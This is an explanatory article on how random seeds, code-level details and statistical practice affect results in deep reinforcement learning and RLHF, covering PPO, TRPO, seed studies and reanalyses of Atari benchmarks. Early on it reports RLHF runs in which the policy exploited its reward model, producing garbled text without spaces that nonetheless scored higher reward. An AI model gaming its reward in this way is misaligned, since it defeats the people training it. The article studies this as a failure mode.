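# How random seeds and code details change results in deep reinforcement learning and RLHF

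## What a reinforcement-learning training run is and what can change its result

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make actions with good scores more likely. Researchers developed deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, largely on video games and simulated robots. Developers now also use it on language models, often as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a second network fitted to people's preferences. A training run is one complete execution of the training program, from starting weights to final weights, and two runs of the same program can produce quite different models.

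Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI system that summarises Reddit posts. They trained a one-billion-parameter model four times with the same code, data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as starting weights, data order and sampled words. In two of the four runs, the model drifted far from its starting point and began to write whole sentences without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5, which the team used as a judge, preferred the output of these two runs to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues report no such collapse for the other two seeds. The failed runs nevertheless earned higher reward, which is the number that the program was maximising.

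### How a policy learns

The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward is a number received after an action. The return is the sum of rewards to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted, and the goal of training is to maximize the expected return. A return of 10 may be excellent from one state and poor from another, so most algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected. A second network, the value network, often estimates the expected return.

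A policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights θ in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π is the policy, a is the action, s is the state, Â is the estimated advantage, and the average is over a batch of N sampled steps. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the sampled action more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

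The formula justifies one step per batch. Sampling is expensive, so programmers would like to take several, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often produced destructively large updates. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the policy's current probability for an action with its probability when the program sampled the action, and clips the ratio of the two (the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the batch):

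$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the clipping range ε is 0.2 and the probability of an action with an advantage of +2 has risen by half, so the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Clipping reduces the ratio to 1.2, which gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The term is the smaller of the two products, 2.4, and it stays the same if the probability rises further, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 instead, the unclipped product is −3 and the clipped product is −2.4. The smaller is now −3, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient is not zero and the update can lower the probability of an action that should have become less likely but became more likely.

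In the 2017 tests of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 and the same objective without clipping scored −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same clipped formula as background to its own method. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits each update with an explicit constraint. The later Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no value network because it scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

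Clipping only removes the incentive to push ratios beyond the clipping range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first step on each batch is the same as it would be without clipping, because every ratio is still 1. The size of that step depends on the optimiser, and it can move ratios outside the range.

That starting value of exactly 1 provides an easy test of the code. Before the first update on a new batch, the current and old policies are the same network. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a guide to writing PPO from scratch, treats any other value on the first minibatch as a sign of a bug, because it means the program has failed to reproduce the probabilities it used for sampling. Dropout, which randomly switches off units of a network during training, interferes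 with this test because the same token gets a different probability on the second pass. Huang and colleagues disable it for this reason.

### The three steps of RLHF

In RLHF, reinforcement learning is one stage of a longer pipeline. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate human examples by predicting the next token. In the Reddit case, the examples are about 117,000 summaries.

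Next comes the reward model. People read two summaries of the same post and mark the better one. Huang and colleagues copy the fine-tuned model, give it a new output layer with random starting weights, and train it to produce a single score r for a prompt x and an answer y. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\right)\right]$$

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, φ the reward model's weights, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores for the two answers give a loss of about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to about 0.13.

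In the last step PPO trains the policy on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, here the fine-tuned model from the first step:

$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The log term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. In the two failed runs the divergence reached about 50 and 85. At the team's β of 0.05, this subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, but the reward model scored the garbled text highly enough to outweigh the penalty. Huang and colleagues varied the seed in all three steps, so their result does not isolate the reinforcement-learning step as the cause.

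### Where variation enters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) separates intrinsic causes of variation, such as seeds and the properties of the environment, from extrinsic ones, such as hyperparameters and codebases. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, like the learning rate. In practice, the seed is set alongside the hyperparameters, as in the function documented in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, which takes `seed=0` and the hyperparameter `clip_ratio=0.2` in the same argument list.

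One seed usually controls several random processes. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) studied these separately in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, and trained it on the Atari game Breakout. Then they reintroduced one source of randomness at a time, with five runs for each.

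| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Order of sampled training data | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Random behaviour of the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

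Five runs are too few to trust the ranking. The difference in spread between starting weights and exploratory actions was not statistically significant. When the team scored each run by its best point instead of its last, the spread from the order of the training data rose from the smallest in the table to 21% because of one outlier. The row for the game's randomness comes from a harder version of Breakout. The safer conclusion is that any one of these sources alone was enough to make the runs' results differ, including rounding, which a fixed seed does not control.

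Changing a single hyperparameter can greatly change the result. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and left the other settings at their defaults, the average return fell from 2,790 to 61.

Implementation details are choices in the code that the published description omits or barely mentions. For example, Adam, the optimiser that PPO programs normally use, has a small constant called epsilon. OpenAI's PPO code sets it to 0.00001, with no option to change it. That is a thousand times the default in the software library PyTorch, and the PPO paper does not mention the value. Engstrom and colleagues use a narrower term, code-level optimisation, for details that deliberately alter how the algorithm trains, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation. They do not count the choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow as a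 code-level optimisation.

Results can also change between software versions, even within one official codebase. The ICLR Blog Track guide lists Breakout scores for three versions of OpenAI's PPO code: 274.8 in the 2017 paper, 114.3 in OpenAI's 2018 benchmark of a rewritten version, and about 409 in the guide's own run of the last version, from January 2020. A comparison with "OpenAI's PPO" from those years could refer to any of the three.

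Results can also change because of bugs, which make a program do something its author did not intend, such as produce a ratio of 0.97 on the first minibatch. An undocumented choice, such as the epsilon value, works as intended, but a reader of the paper cannot know about it. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, many test tasks stop at a time limit, such as 500 steps for balancing a pole, even if the pole is still upright. A program should then estimate what the policy would have gone on to earn, but OpenAI's code does not. The guide says that it should, but copies the omission to match the original's results. So a suspected flaw can become part of what "PPO" means in practice, and correcting it would count as a departure from the standard version.

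### What "reproducible" can mean

Repeating a run means executing the same code with the same seed under the same conditions and getting the same numbers. Nagarajan and colleagues call this replicability and achieved it on a single machine, down to identical weights. The same program produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different graphics processor, operating system and library versions. Exact repetition helps investigators find out why a run went as it did, but it gives no evidence that the result was more than luck, because a lucky run repeats just as exactly.

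Reproducing a result by writing new code from its published description is harder. For PPO, the description was not enough. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", an ICLR Blog Track guide, matched the original scores by working through the revision history of OpenAI's source code, and it gives the details as a checklist.

A finding can also hold under changed conditions, such as new seeds, models or tasks, if the conclusion stays the same even when the exact numbers differ. OpenAI's summarisation work found that RLHF gives better summaries as models grow. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different family of models, Pythia, and with a single learning rate, whereas OpenAI had searched for one separately at each step. The pattern held although two of their four smallest policies had collapsed, so a general claim about a method may be sound even if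 the outcome of any single run is uncertain.

### Why small differences grow

In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data, so an early mistake changes which examples come later. In supervised learning the dataset exists before training starts, and two runs with different seeds see the same examples in a different order. A slightly different reinforcement-learning policy takes a different action, reaches a different state, and learns from that state, which changes the policy further. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. Their rounding experiment shows it most clearly because its five runs shared every seed and every line of code. The runs took identical actions for tens of thousands of steps, until a tiny numerical difference changed one action and the runs began learning from different data. After 20 million steps, the standard deviation of their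 scores was 12% of the mean.

Language models go through the same loop. Huang and colleagues sampled a million summaries in batches of 512, which makes about 1,950 rounds, each using the policy produced by the previous round. Their reward models instead learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, and the one-billion-parameter versions performed almost identically across the four seeds, with 62.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. This difference suggests that the loop increases variation between seeds, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy on ordinary summaries is a poor guide to how a reward model scores text with no spaces in it, and the four models may have differed on such text.

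RLHF adds a hazard because its reward model is reliable only near the kind of text that people compared, whereas a video game's score stays valid whatever the policy does. A run that drifts away from such text by chance may find high scores for bad writing and then learn to produce more of it. The KL penalty is partly meant to prevent this, but keeping its coefficient, β, fixed does not determine how far a run drifts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who built an early version of the pipeline, found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). In some experiments, they had the program adjust β by at most 2% per update to steer each run towards a chosen KL value. They also left error bars off a chart of their human evaluations because they had no estimate of what they identified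 as the largest source of variance, randomness across training runs.

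## The 2017 study of random seeds and codebases, and the statistics that followed

A researcher who proposes a new reinforcement-learning algorithm usually trains it a few times and plots the average return next to that of an older algorithm. Henderson and colleagues checked how many runs were averaged in seven papers of the time. Two papers averaged only their best runs, the top five in one and the top two or three in the other. The rest used between three and nine runs, most often five. If two averages of five runs can differ widely by chance, a new algorithm may look better than an old one without being better. In 2017 the team set out to measure how much published results depend on the seed, the codebase and other choices that often went unreported.

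### Four algorithms, five runs each

They tested TRPO, PPO, ACKTR and DDPG. ACKTR is a policy-gradient method that limits its updates much as TRPO does. DDPG trains one network to estimate the return of each action and a second network, the policy, to choose actions with high estimates. The robots were jointed figures in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, mainly HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the less stable Hopper. Each run lasted 2 million time steps. The team changed one setting at a time and ran every setting five times, with the same five seeds throughout.

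With default settings, the mean returns and their 95% confidence intervals were as follows.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 1,254 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
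| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

DDPG comes first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, while TRPO does the reverse. Showing only the HalfCheetah results would therefore be very misleading about both. Returns can also be misleading. On Swimmer, a policy that curls up and flails without really swimming earns about 130, more than three of the four algorithms averaged.

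The intervals are wide. DDPG's mean on HalfCheetah is 30% higher than ACKTR's, but a t-test on the five runs of each gave p = 0.10. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference, which is roughly how far the difference would move if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}$$

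Here x̄ is a method's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores across runs, and n is the number of runs per method. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. A 30% lead across five runs did not meet that standard.

### Ten identical runs, split in two

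In the study's best-known experiment, the team trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training steps) within each group. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the team reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for the difference between them.

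Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), a team that overlapped with Henderson's, had already published the same two numbers, to four decimal places, in the workshop paper *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. The matching figures suggest that both papers report the same runs, although Islam and colleagues described ten runs with their best-tuned settings, while Henderson and colleagues described default settings. Islam and colleagues also ran the experiment on Hopper, where the two groups did not differ significantly (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

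The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the runs were split. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will always look dramatic. Sorting ten typical scores from a single normal distribution and comparing the top five with the bottom five gives a t of about 4.2 and a p of about 0.003. Both teams call their split random, which rules out deliberate sorting. But Islam and colleagues were asking whether a significant difference was *possible*, and neither team's description of the experiment gives the number of splits they tried. Even a single random split has a 1 in 126 chance, or 0.8%, of producing the most extreme division. A p-value of 0.0016 is smaller than that, so it must depend on the t-test's assumption about the shape of the distribution as well as on how the runs were divided.

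The reported t and p values are also inconsistent. For two groups of five, a t of 9.09 corresponds to a p of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. The paper describes an average t-test across the whole of training, which probably means that the researchers ran the test at many points along the learning curves and averaged the results. Neighbouring points on a curve are strongly correlated, because a run that is ahead after a million steps will usually still be ahead a few thousand steps later. Hundreds of such tests on the same ten runs therefore contain little more information than one, and an average of p-values is not itself a p-value. The experiment shows that two five-run averages of one program can look very different, but not how often this happens.

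In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a statistical test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. Their first example compared five runs each of what they presented as two algorithms on HalfCheetah, using one final score per run instead of a whole curve. The difference was significant (p = 0.031), although both groups came from the same DDPG program. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test (the version above, which allows the two methods to have different spreads) gave a false positive slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. This is much less worrying than the 2017 result, and it suggests that standard tests still work tolerably on five runs of a noisy algorithm.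 The danger is in judging two averages by eye, or in running many comparisons and publishing the one that stands out. Islam and colleagues noted that some public codebases even included a routine to search for the best seed.

### Three programs called TRPO

Researchers who need an older algorithm for comparison often use whatever implementation is at hand. Henderson and colleagues ran three versions of TRPO with the same default network of two hidden layers with 64 units each. Their table identifies the versions only by citation. The 2015 entry, the TRPO paper, is the original code, and the 2017 entry is OpenAI Baselines. The 2016 entry is rllab, a library that Duan, Chen and colleagues released with *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) so that others could reproduce and compare results. The ± figures are standard errors over five runs.

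| TRPO codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code (2015) | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab (2016) | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as the Baselines version. A researcher whose new method scored 1,000 could have reported a large improvement over TRPO or a clear failure to match it, depending on which version they downloaded. The order also changes with the task, since Baselines has the highest average on Hopper. A t-test on the published figures finds a significant difference on HalfCheetah between the original code and rllab (p of about 0.02) but not between rllab and Baselines (about 0.16), so five runs support only part of the HalfCheetah ranking. DDPG's scores on HalfCheetah also varied with the implementation. The Baselines version scored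 4,198, a modified rllab version 2,771, and rllab itself 1,573.

Small undocumented choices do not explain all of this. The rllab version of TRPO offered only a linear function for estimating returns, while the other experiments used a neural network. For a chart of learning curves in the supplement, the team also ran rllab and the original code with batches of 20,000 steps instead of the default 5,000. The Baselines version scored 205 here but 1,254 in the comparison of algorithms above, apparently with the same default settings. Henderson and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is larger than the one between rllab and Baselines. The study is therefore good evidence that programs with the same name can perform very differently, but it does not reliably show how much of the difference comes from the code. Engstrom and colleagues later listed nine specific choices in PPO's code and tested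 some of them directly.

Settings that papers do mention can matter just as much. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,201 with the default policy network and −1,180 with a larger one with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, the same change that ruined PPO on Hopper. The team found that the average update with the larger network changed the policy's output probabilities 33.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, which means that clipping at the usual range no longer kept the updates small. They suggest that changing the network may also require retuning the clipping range or the learning rate.

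The same change raised DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579 and barely affected the original TRPO code, so a larger network is not bad in general. Islam and colleagues found the larger network clearly better for TRPO in rllab on HalfCheetah, but in Henderson and colleagues' table, rllab scores 738 with it and 834 without it. The two studies trained for different lengths of time and differed in other settings. Apparently, a finding about network size did not hold across the two studies even though the teams overlapped and used the same library.

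### How many runs a comparison needs

A test can indicate a difference that does not exist, an error the 5% threshold is meant to control, or it can miss a real difference. The probability of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, and it depends on the number of runs.

A standard approximation follows from the t formula. Suppose that both methods have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and that one is truly better by δ. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. It will do so 80% of the time if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

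$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A researcher needs about 16 runs per method to detect a difference as large as the standard deviation, and 64 to detect a difference half that size.

The number of seeds needed depends on the experiment. PPO's score of 2,201 on HalfCheetah had a standard error of 323 over five runs, so the standard deviation between runs was about 323 × √5, or 722. Detecting a 25% improvement, or 550 points, would take 16 × (722/550)², or about 28, runs per method. On Hopper, PPO's standard deviation was only about 139 on a score of 2,790, so three runs per method would be enough to detect the same percentage improvement.

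With very few runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the test requires a larger difference than the approximation implies. The next table corrects for this, and its last column applies the result to PPO on HalfCheetah.

| Runs per method | Difference detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations | As a share of PPO's score on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 102% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 66% |
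| 10 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 16% |

With three runs per method, a new method would have to double PPO's score before the test could reliably detect the improvement. If the true improvement is one standard deviation, the test detects it only about one time in six. When a modest improvement does pass the test, it usually looks far larger than it is, because with three runs a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 2.3 times the measured standard deviation.

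Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with p = 0.1. They calculated that if the true difference was as large as the observed one, a one-sided test (which looks for a difference in one direction only) would miss it 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten. They then did ten runs of each and got averages of 3,690 and 5,323, with p = 0.0037, so a team that had stopped at five might have dropped a real improvement.

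The least reliable input to any such calculation is σ, the standard deviation, which small pilot studies underestimate on average, sometimes badly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the correct answer is 17 runs, but a five-run pilot study that underestimates σ by 40% gives seven. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula prescribes. They also recommend a significance threshold stricter than 5%. This is demanding advice, since 20 pilot runs per method is more than most of the papers they were criticising had used for their final results.

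### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

A bootstrap interval is an alternative to the t-test that does not assume the scores follow a bell curve. The researcher draws five scores at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. To compare two methods, the researcher resamples the scores of both, records the difference between their averages each time, and checks whether the interval for that difference contains zero.

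Bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. With five scores, resampling gives a standard error √(4/5) of the correct size, or about 11% too small, and doesn't account for how poorly five scores represent the full distribution. For bell-shaped scores, these errors together produce false positives about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The rate was around 10% in Colas and colleagues' test on real runs, and they advise against the method for fewer than 20 runs. Henderson and colleagues had used it with five, including in a check on whether five runs would reveal a 25% improvement. In that check, the improvement was significant in every simulation for TRPO on Hopper and in none for DDPG on HalfCheetah, as their spreads would suggest. But for PPO on HalfCheetah, the improvement appeared as a significant loss in 28% of the simulations. Either five runs are too few for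 this check, or the check contains a mistake.

Atari research had a different difficulty, which was computing time. An experiment covers dozens of games, and five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) charted the number of runs in well-known papers and found that five or fewer had been common since the first deep Q-learning results on Atari. They doubted that many more runs would be practical, so they looked for ways to draw better conclusions from a small number of runs.

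Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with only two to three hours of play for each. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each, far more than ordinary projects can, and then drew small random subsets of the runs to simulate the results of a typical paper. Papers on this benchmark usually averaged the runs for each game, scaled the averages so that a random player scores 0 and a human scores 1, and reported the median across games. This median was very unstable. Comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of 20% even with 100 runs on each side. The team estimated that about 50 to 100 runs were needed, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

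The median is also biased, so its expected value depends on the number of runs. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's advantage over its nearest competitor in the comparison.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all runs of all games and averages the middle half. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 20, the mean is 2.9, almost entirely because of the last score. The median is 0.35 and depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean is the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.45. Outliers as large as 20 do occur, and on the game James Bond, two of the algorithms in the study scored more than 50 times the human level. Because the interquartile mean uses half of the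 data, it varies less than the median and needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement. However, it ignores the extremes, so if the worst tenth of an algorithm's runs score zero, its interquartile mean is the same as if they had scored slightly below the rest.

They estimate the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game and recalculates the overall score each time. This partly answers Colas and colleagues' objection, because 26 games with ten runs each give 260 scores, and the errors for individual games tend to average out. When the team checked the intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm, those based on ten runs per game contained the true value about as often as they should, but those based on three were too narrow. The intervals also treat the games as fixed, so they reflect how results would vary with new seeds on these 26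 games, but not how they would vary with other games.

A performance profile shows what a single number hides. For every possible score τ, it plots the fraction of runs that scored higher:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{(m,n) : x_{m,n} > \tau\}}{M \times N}$$

M is the number of games, N is the number of runs per game, and x is the score of run n on game m. The numerator counts the runs that scored above τ, and the denominator is the total number of runs. In the example with eight scores, the profile is 0.375 at τ = 0.5 because three of the eight scores are higher than 0.5. An algorithm whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every level of performance, but the curves usually cross. The profiles of IQN and Rainbow, two well-known Atari algorithms, cross at about twice the human level. IQN has more runs above that level, while Rainbow does better below it. Which algorithm is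 better then depends on what the user wants, and running more seeds will not settle the question.

### Which published comparisons changed

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to results that other researchers had already published.

| Published claim | Benchmark | After reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| CURL beats DER | Atari 100k | Strong support for the opposite |
| OTR beats DER | Atari 100k | DER may be better |
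| M-IQN beats Rainbow | Atari, 200 million frames | Intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 is substantially better than DQN | Atari, 200 million frames | Intervals overlap once DQN uses the Adam optimiser |
| UCB-DrAC beats PLR | Procgen, 16 generated games | 40–50% chance that it does better |
| Various new methods beat earlier ones | DeepMind Control Suite, six robot tasks | Most do not consistently rank above the methods they claimed to beat |

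Only the first row is a clear reversal, and random seeds were not the main cause. CURL's developers had reported the best score reached during training, while DER's figure was the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its result rose far above CURL's. Averaging more runs would not have exposed this difference in scoring, because the average maximum would still be higher than the average final score.

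The other rows mostly show that the evidence was insufficient. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equal, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the proper calculation is an interval for the difference. In the Procgen row, the percentage is the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game, so 50% means that each is equally likely to do better. Many other improvements claimed on Procgen scored only 50–70%. This percentage does not measure the size of the gain, so a method that is 1% better in every run on every game would score 100%.

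The two statistical papers give different advice on what a researcher should report. Colas and colleagues recommend a significance test with a strict threshold. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests, because readers tend to take "not significant" to mean "no difference", and because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. They prefer intervals and ask researchers to publish every run's score so that others can redo the analysis. An interval is usually more useful to a reader because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data, and a very wide range clearly shows that three or five runs were too few to answer the question. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that fixing the random seeds does not solve the problem and might favour some algorithms over others.

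### A recent case with little variation between seeds

The spread between runs is not always large. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, studied four algorithms that learn to reach goals using only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They tried 64 combinations of two hyperparameters on each of four tasks, with five seeds for each combination. Averaged over combinations and algorithms, the variance in success rate between seeds was 0.0025 to 0.0043, depending on the task, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

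Hyperparameters mattered much more. On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, an algorithm called GCIQL reached 70% success with its best settings but averaged 34% over all 64 combinations of settings. Only 3% of the combinations came within a tenth of the best result, compared with 59% for another algorithm, QRL.

The study's design does not establish that the seed variance was small because fixed data leaves no room for the cascading effect. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and, at the start of each new phase, restarted all the runs from one shared checkpoint, taken from a typical run of the best combination so far. They measured the variance in the last phase, so the five seeds had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the data and the choice of training goals. Starting weights had produced the largest spread in Nagarajan and colleagues'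 experiment on Breakout. The average also includes many combinations that hardly ever succeed and so have little room to vary. For QRL and one other algorithm, the more successful combinations were often the more variable ones.

Comparing algorithms with similar scores can take many runs, even when the spread between runs is small. On the same maze, the two best algorithms reached 84% and 83% at their best settings. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the formula gives 16 × (6/1)², or 576, runs of each algorithm to detect a true difference of one point.

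## PPO and TRPO compared with their undocumented code held equal

Henderson and colleagues compared codebases and showed that two implementations of TRPO can score very differently. So when OpenAI's PPO implementation outscores a TRPO implementation, the cause may be the algorithm or something else in the code. Engstrom and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing the undocumented parts from PPO and adding similar ones to TRPO.

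### TRPO's constraint and PPO's substitute for it

A batch of data shows how to improve the policy that produced it, but it is a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. TRPO therefore looks for the best new policy within a fixed distance of the old one:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right] \le \delta$$

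Here ρ is the probability ratio from PPO's formula, and δ is the largest average KL divergence allowed between the old and new policies. For a robot with one motor, the policy might be a normal distribution over the forces the motor can apply. If the standard deviation σ stays the same, the KL divergence equals the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². With δ at 0.04, the value Engstrom and colleagues used for TRPO on Walker2d, one update can move the mean by up to about 0.28σ.

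In theory, TRPO's limit on the KL divergence should hold in every state, but implementations only enforce it on average over the states in the batch. They also approximate the objective as a linear function of the weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. Even with these approximations, each update takes a lot of computation. Schulman and colleagues add that TRPO does not work with dropout or with networks that share weights between the policy and the value function.

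PPO was designed to be as reliable as TRPO while using only ordinary gradient steps. The PPO paper compared two substitutes for TRPO's constraint, clipping and a penalty for KL divergence subtracted from the objective. On seven robot tasks, clipping scored 0.82 and the best version with a penalty scored 0.74. PPO with clipping also outperformed TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of the tasks. Engstrom and colleagues write that this gain is usually credited to clipping.

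### Nine additions in OpenAI's code

OpenAI's PPO program contains much more than the clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues list nine code-level optimisations in it.

| Optimisation | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the value network's estimates can usefully move in one round of updates |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a running standard deviation |
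| Orthogonal initialisation | Starts each layer with weight vectors at right angles to one another, scaled by a factor that depends on the layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers Adam's learning rate as training goes on, for some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Shifts and rescales the robot's sensor readings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
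| Observation clipping | Cuts off readings outside a range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Tanh activations | Passes the output of each hidden unit through a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1 |
| Global gradient clipping | Shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds 0.5 |

Value clipping changes the loss that trains the value network. The PPO paper gives this loss as the squared difference between the network's estimate V and a target return. The code instead uses

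$$L^{V} = \max\left[\left(V_\theta - V_{targ}\right)^2,\ \left(\mathrm{clip}\left(V_\theta,\ V_{old}-\epsilon,\ V_{old}+\epsilon\right) - V_{targ}\right)^2\right]$$

where V_old is the estimate from before the update and ε is the same number that clips the probability ratios. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. If the estimate has already risen to 11, the first term is (11 − 12)² = 1. The second is (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24, which is larger and doesn't depend on the current estimate, so the gradient is zero and the estimate stops improving. An estimate that has moved the wrong way, to 9, gives 9 and 4.84. The larger term is now the ordinary one, and the gradient pushes the estimate back towards the target.

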